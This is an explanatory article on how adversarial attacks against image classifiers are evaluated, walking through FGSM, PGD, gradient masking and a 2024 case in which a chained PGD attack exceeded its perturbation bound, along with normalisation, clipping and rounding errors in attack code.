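# Implementation bugs in adversarial attacks and how to test attack code

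## What does an attack measure, and how can a coding error change the result?

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In image classification, the usual setting, a model might label a photograph of a cat "truck" after changes that a person would not notice. An adversarial attack is a program that searches for such changes. Researchers run attacks to measure robustness, which is roughly how often a model still answers correctly under attack. A defence is a change to a model or its training that is meant to increase robustness.

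In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gathered accuracy figures for 98 models with published results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On average, these models classified 87.49% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. Measuring accuracy on unaltered images only requires running the model, but the result under attack depends on a search program, and a bug in that program can raise or lower it.

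Tiny changes to an input do damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model, which multiplies every input value by a weight and sums the results. If each of the $n$ input values moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 3,072. With an $m$ of 0.01 (a made-up figure) and a change of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the sum rises by 0.96. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

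### The rules of an attack

If an attacker could change an image without limit, fooling a classifier would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a cat with a truck. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which is the stated rules of the attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that the threat model cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows less, for instance only the model's answers to a limited number of inputs.

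Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the changed one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. Most work on images measures $\delta$ by an $\ell_p$ norm, and most often by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single input value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change it makes to any single value. If it changes three values by 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02, its norm is 0.03, and the norm would be the same if every other value in the image also changed by 0.03. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, sets it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Bounds like these are supposed to be small enough that the image's true label stays the same.

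There is a second limit, which is easy to forget because it sounds too obvious to state. The result must still be an image. If the code stores pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 1.02 corresponds to no colour at all. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write both limits into the definition of an adversarial example. For an image with $d$ values and correct label $y$, and a model $f$, the changed image counts only if

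$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here $f$ must be the model under evaluation, and the distance is measured from the original image. An example that meets all the conditions is valid. If a defence claims to withstand perturbations up to a given size, examples with larger perturbations do not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues make this a rule for anyone who publishes an attack.

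### How FGSM and PGD search

An attack can't try every perturbation. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only stay the same, rise by $\varepsilon$ or fall by $\varepsilon$, there would be $3^{3072}$ combinations. Attacks mostly use gradients instead. A loss function $L(x, y)$ is high when the model does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per input value, and the sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss.

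The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step along those signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the step cannot exceed the perturbation bound. But it can push a value outside the pixel range. On a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 250 raised by 8 becomes 258, and the code has to clip it to 255.

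Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects the result after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack models and to train more robust ones. With both limits written out, the update from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,1]^d}\Big(\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)\Big)$$

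The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a candidate to the nearest point of the set in the subscript. The inner projection is onto $B_\varepsilon(x)$, the $\varepsilon$-ball, which contains everything within $\varepsilon$ of the original image. The outer one is onto the valid pixel range. For the ℓ∞ norm both amount to clipping each value separately, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives them as a single expression. For a candidate value $z_i$ on the 0–255 scale, the clipped value is

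$$\min\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; z_i\}\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$, an attack can change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 250 to anything from 242 to 255.

The inner clip keeps the total change within $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which described an early form of this attack, used steps of one brightness level and took ten steps for $\varepsilon = 8$. Without the clip, ten steps in one direction would move a value two levels past the limit. The ball also has to stay centred on the original $x$. If the code centres it on the current candidate $x^t$, the clip limits each step but not their sum.

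PGD usually starts from a random point inside the ball, and careful evaluators run it several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images and found that the final loss values were close together. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based searches would do little better, but granted that PGD might have missed isolated inputs with much higher loss. Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, so it does not apply to a defence that changes how gradients behave.

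### Why the result is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is out of reach for models of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that with norm limits like these the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. If $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of $x$, and $a(x)$ is whatever the attack returns for it, then over $n$ test inputs

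$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in S(x_i)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the true robust accuracy and the right side is the measured one. The inequality holds image by image: a model that is right on every allowed version of an image is also right on the particular version that the attack returned. But this needs $a(x_i)$ to belong to $S(x_i)$. Once the attack returns something outside the allowed set, the measured figure can fall below the true one, and it no longer bounds anything.

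How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that also produced Bunzel's figures, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The models were the same, so the differences came from the attack. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues point out that this bound is often far below the real value.

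Papers that propose attacks tend to report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack found a valid adversarial example. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that only examples within the distance limit $\varepsilon$ count as successes. Definitions differ in which inputs they count. If a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly and still classifies 45 of those correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if only the 90 images count. If all 100 count, it is 45% when the ten original mistakes don't count as successes and 55% when they do. The success rate equals one minus robust accuracy when the model classifies every unaltered input correctly, which is the condition *RobustBlack* (2024) gives for this conversion.

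### What a failed search proves

A claimed adversarial example is easy to check, even without knowing how the attack works. The check consists of subtracting the original, comparing the largest difference with $\varepsilon$, confirming that all values lie in the pixel range, and running the model once.

When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, the result can't be checked the way a success can. The output looks the same whether the image has no adversarial example within the bound or has thousands and the search went in the wrong direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas the defence's designer has to show that no attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how somebody applied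 them.

An attack's search can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Gradient masking is any property of a defence, or of its code, that makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein demonstrate a case that arises when a classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities. If the scores are large enough, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. When they divided all the scores of one such model by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD began to find adversarial examples.

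Two standard repairs deal with components that gradients cannot pass through properly:

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence exactly as it is when computing the model's answer, but swaps the troublesome component for a simpler function when computing the gradient. For a step that removes noise and returns nearly the same image, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.
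- Expectation over transformation (EoT) is for defences that make random choices. It averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness, so that the attack does not chase the accidents of a single draw.

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence being tested. Even adaptive attacks can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which their own designers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

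### Two directions of error

Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. For 60 of them no adversarial example exists within 8/255, and for the other 40 at least one does. The true robust accuracy is 60%, though nobody running the evaluation knows this. Here is what three attacks might report (the counts are invented):

| Attack | Claimed examples | Valid examples | Reported robust accuracy |
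|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, imperfect search | 36 | 36 | 64% |
| Perturbations reach 24/255 | 90 | 15 | 10% |
| Gradients are all zero | 3 | 3 | 97% |

The attack with the correct code misses four vulnerable images, so its 64% is a slightly loose upper bound.

The attack that breaks the bound makes the defence look far weaker than it is. At least 50 of its 90 claimed examples belong to images that have no valid one. Discarding the invalid examples leaves 15, which prove only that robust accuracy is at most 85%. The true figure may be lower, because the program searched in the wrong region and may have missed valid examples closer to the original. A better estimate requires fixing the code and running the attack again.

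With zero gradients, PGD never leaves its starting point, so the three adversarial examples it finds are random starting points that already fooled the model. The 97% robust accuracy is a true upper bound but nearly useless as an estimate. All three examples are valid, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem.

The two errors also have different effects when an evaluation combines several attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Adding a weak attack does no harm, but adding one that exceeds the bound invalidates the combined result, because its invalid successes are counted too. A program can also contain both errors, searching poorly inside too large a region, and still report 60% by accident, so a plausible number is weak evidence that the code is correct.

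Both kinds of error have occurred in published work. A coding error made a defence called Sabre look strong, and a staged attack from 2024 exceeded its own perturbation bound.

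## How did perturbations grow past the limit at each attack stage?

The staged attack from 2024 targeted an image classifier that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) described in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a set of equally small photographs in 100 classes, with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. Most earlier gains in robust accuracy had come from adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Without it, this classifier's reported accuracy was close to that of the best CIFAR-10 models and higher than that of the best CIFAR-100 model. Three months later, a second group reported that the defence had almost no robustness. A bug had made their attack look stronger than it was, but most of their case still held after the correction.

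### How the defence works

The classifier takes copies of each image at four resolutions as input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan shrank every 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarged the small copies back to full size and stacked them with the original, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. A perturbation therefore has to work on coarse and fine versions of the image together, and the noise changes every time the model runs.

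The defence also takes a vote across the network's layers. A deep network processes an image layer by layer, and normally only the last layer produces the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet152, a standard image network, then attacked 128 images to fool the final answer. The classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attack targeted only the final answer. When they attacked the classifier on another layer instead, that classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The defence therefore has to withstand an attacker who knows about the vote and targets all the layers together.

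The voting rule, which they call CrossMax, keeps one badly fooled voter from deciding the result. Suppose two layers give "cat" scores of 5 and 4 and "truck" scores of 1 and 0, while an attacker has driven a third layer to 2 for "cat" and 30 for "truck". The averages are 3.7 for "cat" and 10.3 for "truck", so the single fooled layer wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The "cat" scores become 0, 0 and −28, and the "truck" scores −4, −4 and 0. Next it subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing in this example because both are already 0. Then it takes the median for each class, 0 for "cat" and −4 for "truck", and "cat" wins. (For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest score instead of the median.)

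The same median rule makes gradient attacks harder, because gradient passes only through the voter with the middle value, and that voter can change whenever the image does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this as an advantage, since the attacker has to follow a gradient that can keep changing. But it also means a failed attack may only be a sign of masked gradients.

They investigated this with an ablation (a comparison of versions with parts removed or reordered) and concluded that CrossMax was very likely not the cause. In a related comparison on ten combined networks attacked at 4/255, their chosen order of the two subtractions gave a robust accuracy of 22%, while the alternatives gave between 0% and 4%. That gap alone doesn't rule out CrossMax as the cause, because a variant that hides its gradients better would also score higher.

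For the final figures they used the version of AutoAttack that is meant for models with random components. Accuracy under attack rose as they added parts to a ResNet152:

| Version of the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| Several resolutions, layers vote | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three such voting models combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |

The headline numbers thus belong to three models combined. The 71.88% comes from 128 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list lower accuracies for the individual attacks on the combined models: 68.75% for both attacks on CIFAR-10, and 40.63% and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The gap probably arises because they describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy after feeding the attacked images back to the network. The network then draws new noise, and some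 images that fooled it once no longer do. This is a defensible way to measure the accuracy of a randomised model, provided that the attack was designed to work across many draws of the noise.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning. The attack on it was already public.

### The attack report of November 2024

On 22 November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, a short report on the defence. They argued that its randomness and voting rule severely mask gradients, so AutoAttack had mostly followed useless directions. In the first version, they reported that standard adaptive attack techniques reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The stated bound was 8/255, the same as in the defence paper.

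The attack ran PGD on an image up to 20 times in a row, starting each run where the previous one had stopped. Each run is a stage of the attack and contains many gradient steps. Continuing a search that has made some progress is reasonable if noise and voting make every gradient unreliable.

These stages form a chain, unlike what attack software usually calls restarts. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, runs PGD several times from different random starting points, always with the same $\varepsilon$, and keeps the strongest adversarial example for each image. Those runs don't depend on each other, and if each one respects the perturbation bound, so does every example the program keeps. In a chain, a mistake in what one stage passes to the next carries into every later stage.

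### The clamp was right and its centre was wrong

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents the bug. The code it quotes for one PGD step is correct. After each gradient step, the code clamps the result to the $\varepsilon$-ball around `X`, the image passed to the function.

But the ball is only the right one if `X` is the original image. In the first stage it was. In the second, the loop around the PGD function passed in the first stage's output as `X`, and the function duly measured the next 8/255 from there. Reduced to its outline (a sketch, with invented names), the faulty loop does this:

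```
current = original
for stage in range(20):
    current = pgd(current, epsilon)
```

The third line looks correct because `pgd` clamps its result, but the clamp only limits the distance between the function's input and output in each call. An automatic test inside the function would compare those same two images and pass at every stage. Only someone who compares the last output with the original input would see the fault.

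To see how far the faulty loop can go, write $x^{(0)} = x$ for the original image and $x^{(k)}$ for the output of stage $k$. The clamp guarantees that consecutive outputs are close:

$$\|x^{(j)} - x^{(j-1)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every stage } j .$$

The total perturbation is the sum of the changes made in the separate stages, since all the intermediate images cancel out when one adds them up. The triangle inequality states that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

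$$\|x^{(k)} - x\|_\infty = \Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x^{(j)} - x^{(j-1)}\big)\Big\|_\infty \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|x^{(j)} - x^{(j-1)}\|_\infty \le k\,\varepsilon .$$

After $k$ stages, the bound on the perturbation is $k\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and 20 stages, that is 160/255, or 63% of the full brightness range.

The norm need not reach its upper limit of $k\varepsilon$, since a value that goes up by 8 in one stage and down by 8 in the next is back where it began. But a single value that moves in the same direction every time is enough to bring the norm to the limit. Every stage of the attack tries to raise the same loss, so many values are likely to keep moving in the same direction. The norm should therefore stay close to $k\varepsilon$, at least early on.

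When Fort reran the code, the perturbation stayed within 8/255 in the first stage. Its norm then grew to about 15.8/255 after the second stage, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.54/255 after the fourth. Each stage could add up to 8/255, so the maximums for those three stages were 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255. The fourth stage added 6.94/255, slightly less than the 8/255 allowed.

Fort writes that perturbations exceeded the bound by up to a factor of 20, while the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* gives a factor of 10. The two figures probably measure different things. A factor of 20 is the maximum possible after 20 stages of 8/255 each. A factor of 10 is close to the result for an image from the attack code that Fort shows, whose perturbation has a norm of about 83/255, or 10.4 times the bound. That image must have gone through at least eleven stages, since ten could change a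 value by at most 80/255. It probably took well over ten, because perturbations grow more slowly than the maximum allows and individual values reach the ends of the pixel range.

### One pixel value, stage by stage

Take a single colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and suppose that the gradient pushes it upwards throughout. With correct code it reaches 108 in the first stage and stays there, because every later stage also measures the limit from 100. With the faulty code the limit moves along with the value:

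| After stage | Correct code | Range allowed | Faulty code | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 92–108 | 108 | 92–108 |
| 2 | 108 | 92–108 | 116 | 84–116 |
| 4 | 108 | 92–108 | 132 | 68–132 |
| 10 | 108 | 92–108 | 180 | 20–180 |
| 19 | 108 | 92–108 | 252 | 0–252 |
| 20 | 108 | 92–108 | 255 | 0–255 |

In the twentieth stage the value would reach 260, but the clip to the pixel range brings it back to 255. This clip keeps the image displayable but doesn't fix the bug. By this stage the allowed range covers the entire pixel scale, so the attack can give this pixel any brightness.

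After 16 stages, the faulty bound allows perturbations of up to 128, which is too large for the test to measure anything about the defence. Every pixel value lies within 127.5 of the midpoint of the 0 to 255 scale, so from then on an attack could turn every photograph in the test set into the same flat grey square. No classifier can tell identical squares apart. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so any model would be right on at most 10% of the squares, and on CIFAR-100 the maximum would be 1%. A robust accuracy of 4% or 1% under perturbations of that size would therefore be unremarkable for any model.

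Some successes in the original run may have been valid. If an image already fooled the model after the first stage, the output at that point was still within 8/255 and was a proper adversarial example. But the final number combined these cases with others, and nobody could separate them without the saved images or the code.

### How to repair the loop without giving up the stages

An attacker who chains PGD runs wants each run to profit from the last. The bug came from giving one image two jobs, as the place where the search starts and as the centre from which the code measures the bound. Fort describes the error as using the previous output for the starting point instead of the original image, but the starting point is harmless as long as the centre stays put. The repair passes the two separately:

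```
current = original
for stage in range(20):
    current = pgd(center=original, start=current, epsilon=epsilon)
```

The function now computes the first gradient at `start` and uses `center` for the clamp. Each gradient step ends with a projection onto the $\varepsilon$-ball around the original image, which removes any accumulated excess, so the output stays within the bound after any number of stages.

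This also means that an attack may leave the permitted region for a while, if it comes back before it finishes. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proposed a search that does so on purpose. They were working with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values instead of taking the largest. The points with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges and corners of the allowed region, where a search may need many steps to find them. In a larger region the same points lie in the interior and are easier to reach. So Croce and Hein split the search into three phases:

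1. The first 30% of the steps search within $3\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. The next 30% search within $2\varepsilon$, starting from the first phase's output after projecting it onto this smaller region.
3. The last 40% search within $\varepsilon$, again after a projection.

All three regions are centred on the original image. If the method is transferred to the ℓ∞ norm with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value of 100 could rise to 124 in the first stage. Projection would then pull it back to 116 at the start of the second stage and 108 at the start of the third. With the faulty loop, the limits after the three stages were 108, 116 and 124. The two programs allow the same distances from the original in opposite order, so only the one with shrinking regions returns a valid result.

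A test that tracks the largest norm during a run would wrongly flag Croce and Hein's method, so the test needs to check the image that the attack returns. For runs of 100 steps, their plots show results for this search only from step 60 onwards, because all earlier points lie outside the allowed region. The search stores the point with the highest loss so far and resets this record at the start of each phase. Without the reset, the attack could return a point from the $3\varepsilon$ phase that exceeds the limit.

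The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* describes using the same schedule of $3\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to attack the defence with APGD. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of it.

### Discovery and correction

Fort had an interest in checking the attack because he had designed the defence. Before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he tried to reproduce the reported results with his own program, which tracked the perturbation's size, but the results did not match. He then read the attackers' code, which was then in a private repository, and found the accumulation. On 10 December, 18 days after the report appeared, its first author, Jie Zhang, agreed by email with Fort's reading of the code. Two days later the senior author, Florian Tramèr, wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate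 mistake, sorry about that."

The bug is simple, but experience in finding other people's evaluation errors evidently did not prevent it. Two of the four people who signed the report, Carlini and Tramèr, had written the best-known work on how defences fail under adaptive attacks. The result did not look suspicious either, because thirteen published defences had fallen to adaptive attacks in Tramèr's earlier study and most specialists would have expected near-zero robust accuracy from another one. Fort's image at 83/255 has clearly visible noise, so opening a handful of the attacked images would probably have been enough to prompt someone to check the perturbation size.

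Fort dated his note 22 January 2025, and the corrected report followed in February. The report acknowledges the bug, explains how perturbations grew to $k \cdot 8/255$ and gives new results. Its authors now verify saved adversarial examples in a separate script.

### What the corrected attack found

On 100 test images from each set, Zhang and colleagues now reported these figures, all at the 8/255 bound:

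| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | First version, with the bug | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 4% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 1% | 13.8% |

Fixing the bug raised the reported robust accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 13 points on CIFAR-100. The increase on CIFAR-100, from 1% to 13.8%, matters more because 1% suggests that the defence does nothing. But a valid attack still removed about 50 of the 62 accuracy points on CIFAR-10 and 34 of the 48 on CIFAR-100. The average CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection kept about 53%.

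With 100 images, a figure near 12% has a standard error of about three points, so the difference between the two datasets means little. A drop of 34 or 50 points is much larger than that error. A single pass over 100 images can only produce whole percentages, so the decimals presumably come from averaging over the model's random choices.

The corrected figures are still upper bounds. They fall slightly further when an image counts as broken if either of the corrected report's two attacks succeeds, so neither attack alone breaks every vulnerable image. The corrected report also takes into account a concurrent evaluation of the defence by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

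### Does a stronger version of the defence hold up?

Fort accepts that properly bounded adaptive attacks hurt the defence, but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". He first argues that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration version of the model, from a public notebook he had put together quickly. He ran his own adaptive attacks, limited to 8/255, on a stronger version using all 54 layers of the ResNet152, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

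It is fair to ask that an attack target the best version of a defence, and a result for the demonstration model may not apply to that version. But the new figure supports the defence less than Fort suggests. The original paper reported 46.29% on CIFAR-100 for the nearest match, a single ResNet152 whose layers vote. If the new figure is close to 20%, the designer's own attack has cut that by more than half. The best CIFAR-100 model that Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed for comparison, which did use adversarial training, had 42.67%.

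Like the other figures, "more than 20%" is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might lower it. The note calls the figure preliminary and omits the number of test images and most of the attack's settings. Without those settings, readers can't judge whether a different attack would lower the figure to the demonstration model's 13.8%.

After the correction, Zhang and colleagues maintain their main conclusion that the original paper overclaimed the defence's robustness, and the evidence so far supports it. However, their own first version overstated the defence's weakness, and Fort is right that a defence at 14% or 20% differs from one at 1%. The two sides' positions are compatible on the numbers, but they disagree about whether the remaining robustness is of interest and what a successful attack means.

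### When the attack also changes what people see

Fort also disputes the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves an image's true label intact. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL in Lausanne, he showed two images that his bounded attacks had altered. The model's label had changed from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model. Fort argues that if people also see a road, the model may not have made a mistake, and that counting the image as a failure understates how well the model classifies images.

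This is a real possibility because CIFAR images are tiny, and a faint, well-placed pattern may change what a viewer sees in a blurry picture. It also fits with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's report from the start that attacks on the defence produce changes a person can interpret, while attacks on ordinary models produce what looks like noise. Based on this, they hypothesized that any model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

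Two images are weak evidence, though. Fort picked them from the attack's successes, and the short list of answers made agreement with the model more likely than a free choice would have. To bring the demonstration model's corrected CIFAR-100 result from 13.8% back to 47.9%, the attack would have to have truly changed what the picture shows in about 34 of the 100 test images. Fort writes only that this happened "not infrequently". A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks together with the unaltered originals, and would do the same for a rival model.

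Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their defence's accuracy under attack with the RobustBench leaderboard, where every changed answer counts as a failure for every model. If the attack changed the true label in some of those cases, other models' scores are too low as well, and this defence wouldn't necessarily gain the most from a recount.

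## In what other ways can an adversarial example break its stated limits?

The staged attack measured its perturbation bound from the wrong image. Code that measures from the right image can still enforce the wrong limit, because the size of a bound like "8/255" depends on the scale of the pixel values. Later steps, such as saving the image or comparing its norm with $\varepsilon$, can introduce other errors. Text attacks have no pixel scale, so they need code that limits how much they change meaning and grammar, and that code can also be wrong.

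### The same number on different scales

Most image classifiers don't work on raw pixel values. A preprocessing step called normalisation first subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)*, a tutorial for an attack library, uses deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean cancels out of a perturbation, but the deviation does not:

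$$\frac{x' - \mu}{\sigma} - \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

If the code applies a limit of $\varepsilon$ to inputs that were normalised by a standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit on pixel values is $\sigma\varepsilon$. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a stated limit of 8/255 becomes 2/255, and with the ImageNet standard deviations it becomes about 1.8/255. The attack then searches a much smaller region than the threat model allows, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Every example it finds is within the stated limit, so a test that only checks for perturbations above that limit will pass.

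Code that attacks normalised inputs should divide the pixel bound $\varepsilon$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$ once. If a programmer converts the bound in a settings file and the attack function converts it again, the limit on pixel values becomes $\varepsilon/\sigma$ instead of $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a bound of 8/255 becomes 32/255, and the defence looks weaker than it is.

A programmer might also convert the limit to normalised units but forget to convert the step size. Torchattacks, another attack library, runs PGD by default for ten steps of 2/255. In normalised units with a deviation of 0.25, each step moves a pixel value by only half a brightness level. Ten steps from the original image cover five levels, so the search can't reach a correctly converted limit of eight.

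Normalisation formulas differ between models. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three from the code of well-known ImageNet classifiers. The table below adds the plain 0-to-1 scale and the SecML values for red, and shows what a bound of 8/255 allows on each scale. In the table, $i$ is the pixel value from 0 to 255.

| Model input | Range | Levels that 8/255 allows | Bound that allows 8 levels |
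|---|---|---|---|
| $i/255$ | 0 to 1 | 8 | 8/255 |
| $i/255 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 8 | 8/255 |
| $2i/255 - 1$ | −1 to 1 | 4 | 16/255 |
| $i - \text{mean}$ | about −124 to 131 | 0.03 | 8 |
| $(i/255 - 0.485)/0.229$ | −2.12 to 2.25 | 1.8 | 0.137 |

The opposite mistake is to pass a bound of 8 to code that expects pixel values between 0 and 1, which removes the limit. CoCalc's *fgsm tutorial* warns that $\varepsilon$ should not exceed 1 on that scale.

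The simplest protection is to make normalisation part of the model. The attack then works on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the gradient passes back through the normalisation as it would through any other layer. Torchattacks requires this because its attacks don't reverse normalisation.

### Values that are not colours

An attack can stay within its norm bound and still produce pixel values outside the valid range. Most pixels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are pure black (0). If FGSM with a bound of 0.3 darkens such a pixel, its value becomes −0.3. The norm of the change is exactly 0.3, so the example passes a norm check.

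Pixel values outside the valid range help the attack because the model still multiplies them by its weights. If the gradient's signs are evenly split, about half the changes to black pixels would make them negative, and correct clipping removes those changes. The error is hard to see because programs that display or save images usually clip the values themselves, so the picture on the screen is valid even though the input that fooled the model was not.

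A user of a small FGSM program on GitHub questioned whether it was testing the model on the right image. He proposed undoing the normalisation, clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1, and normalising again before running the model. Clipping to that range only makes sense on the pixel scale, so the normalisation has to be undone first.

Clipping on the wrong scale can do more damage than not clipping at all. Suppose the code clips normalised ImageNet inputs to the range from 0 to 1. In the red channel, 0 corresponds to a pixel value of about 124 and 1 to about 182, so the red value of a black pixel jumps by about 124 levels. The usual PGD update applies the range clip last, so no later step pulls the value back within $\varepsilon$. The attack would wash out the photograph and record any resulting misclassification as a success. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 is also wrong for inputs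 between −0.5 and 0.5, even though 8/255 is the right $\varepsilon$ on that scale.

### Rounding and compression

Attacks usually work with fractions of a brightness level, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an example rounds every value. If a perturbation changes each value by 0.4 levels, rounding removes it and the file contains the original image.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, expected rounding pixel values to whole numbers to "slightly degrade" their adversarial examples. Where it did, they searched nearby whole-number images for one that still worked. They noted that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a bound of 0.1 but can't be ignored for their own attack, which finds much smaller perturbations. They measured all their reported success rates after rounding.

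Many later attacks skipped that step. Bu and colleagues examined 35 published methods and judged that 29 had what they call the discretisation problem. They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings, converted the results to whole-number images and tested the models again. The ImageNet tests used one image from each of 100 classes. The Carlini–Wagner tool's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest perturbation that works, fell from 100% to 23%, and NES-PGD, a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, fell from 100% to 53%.

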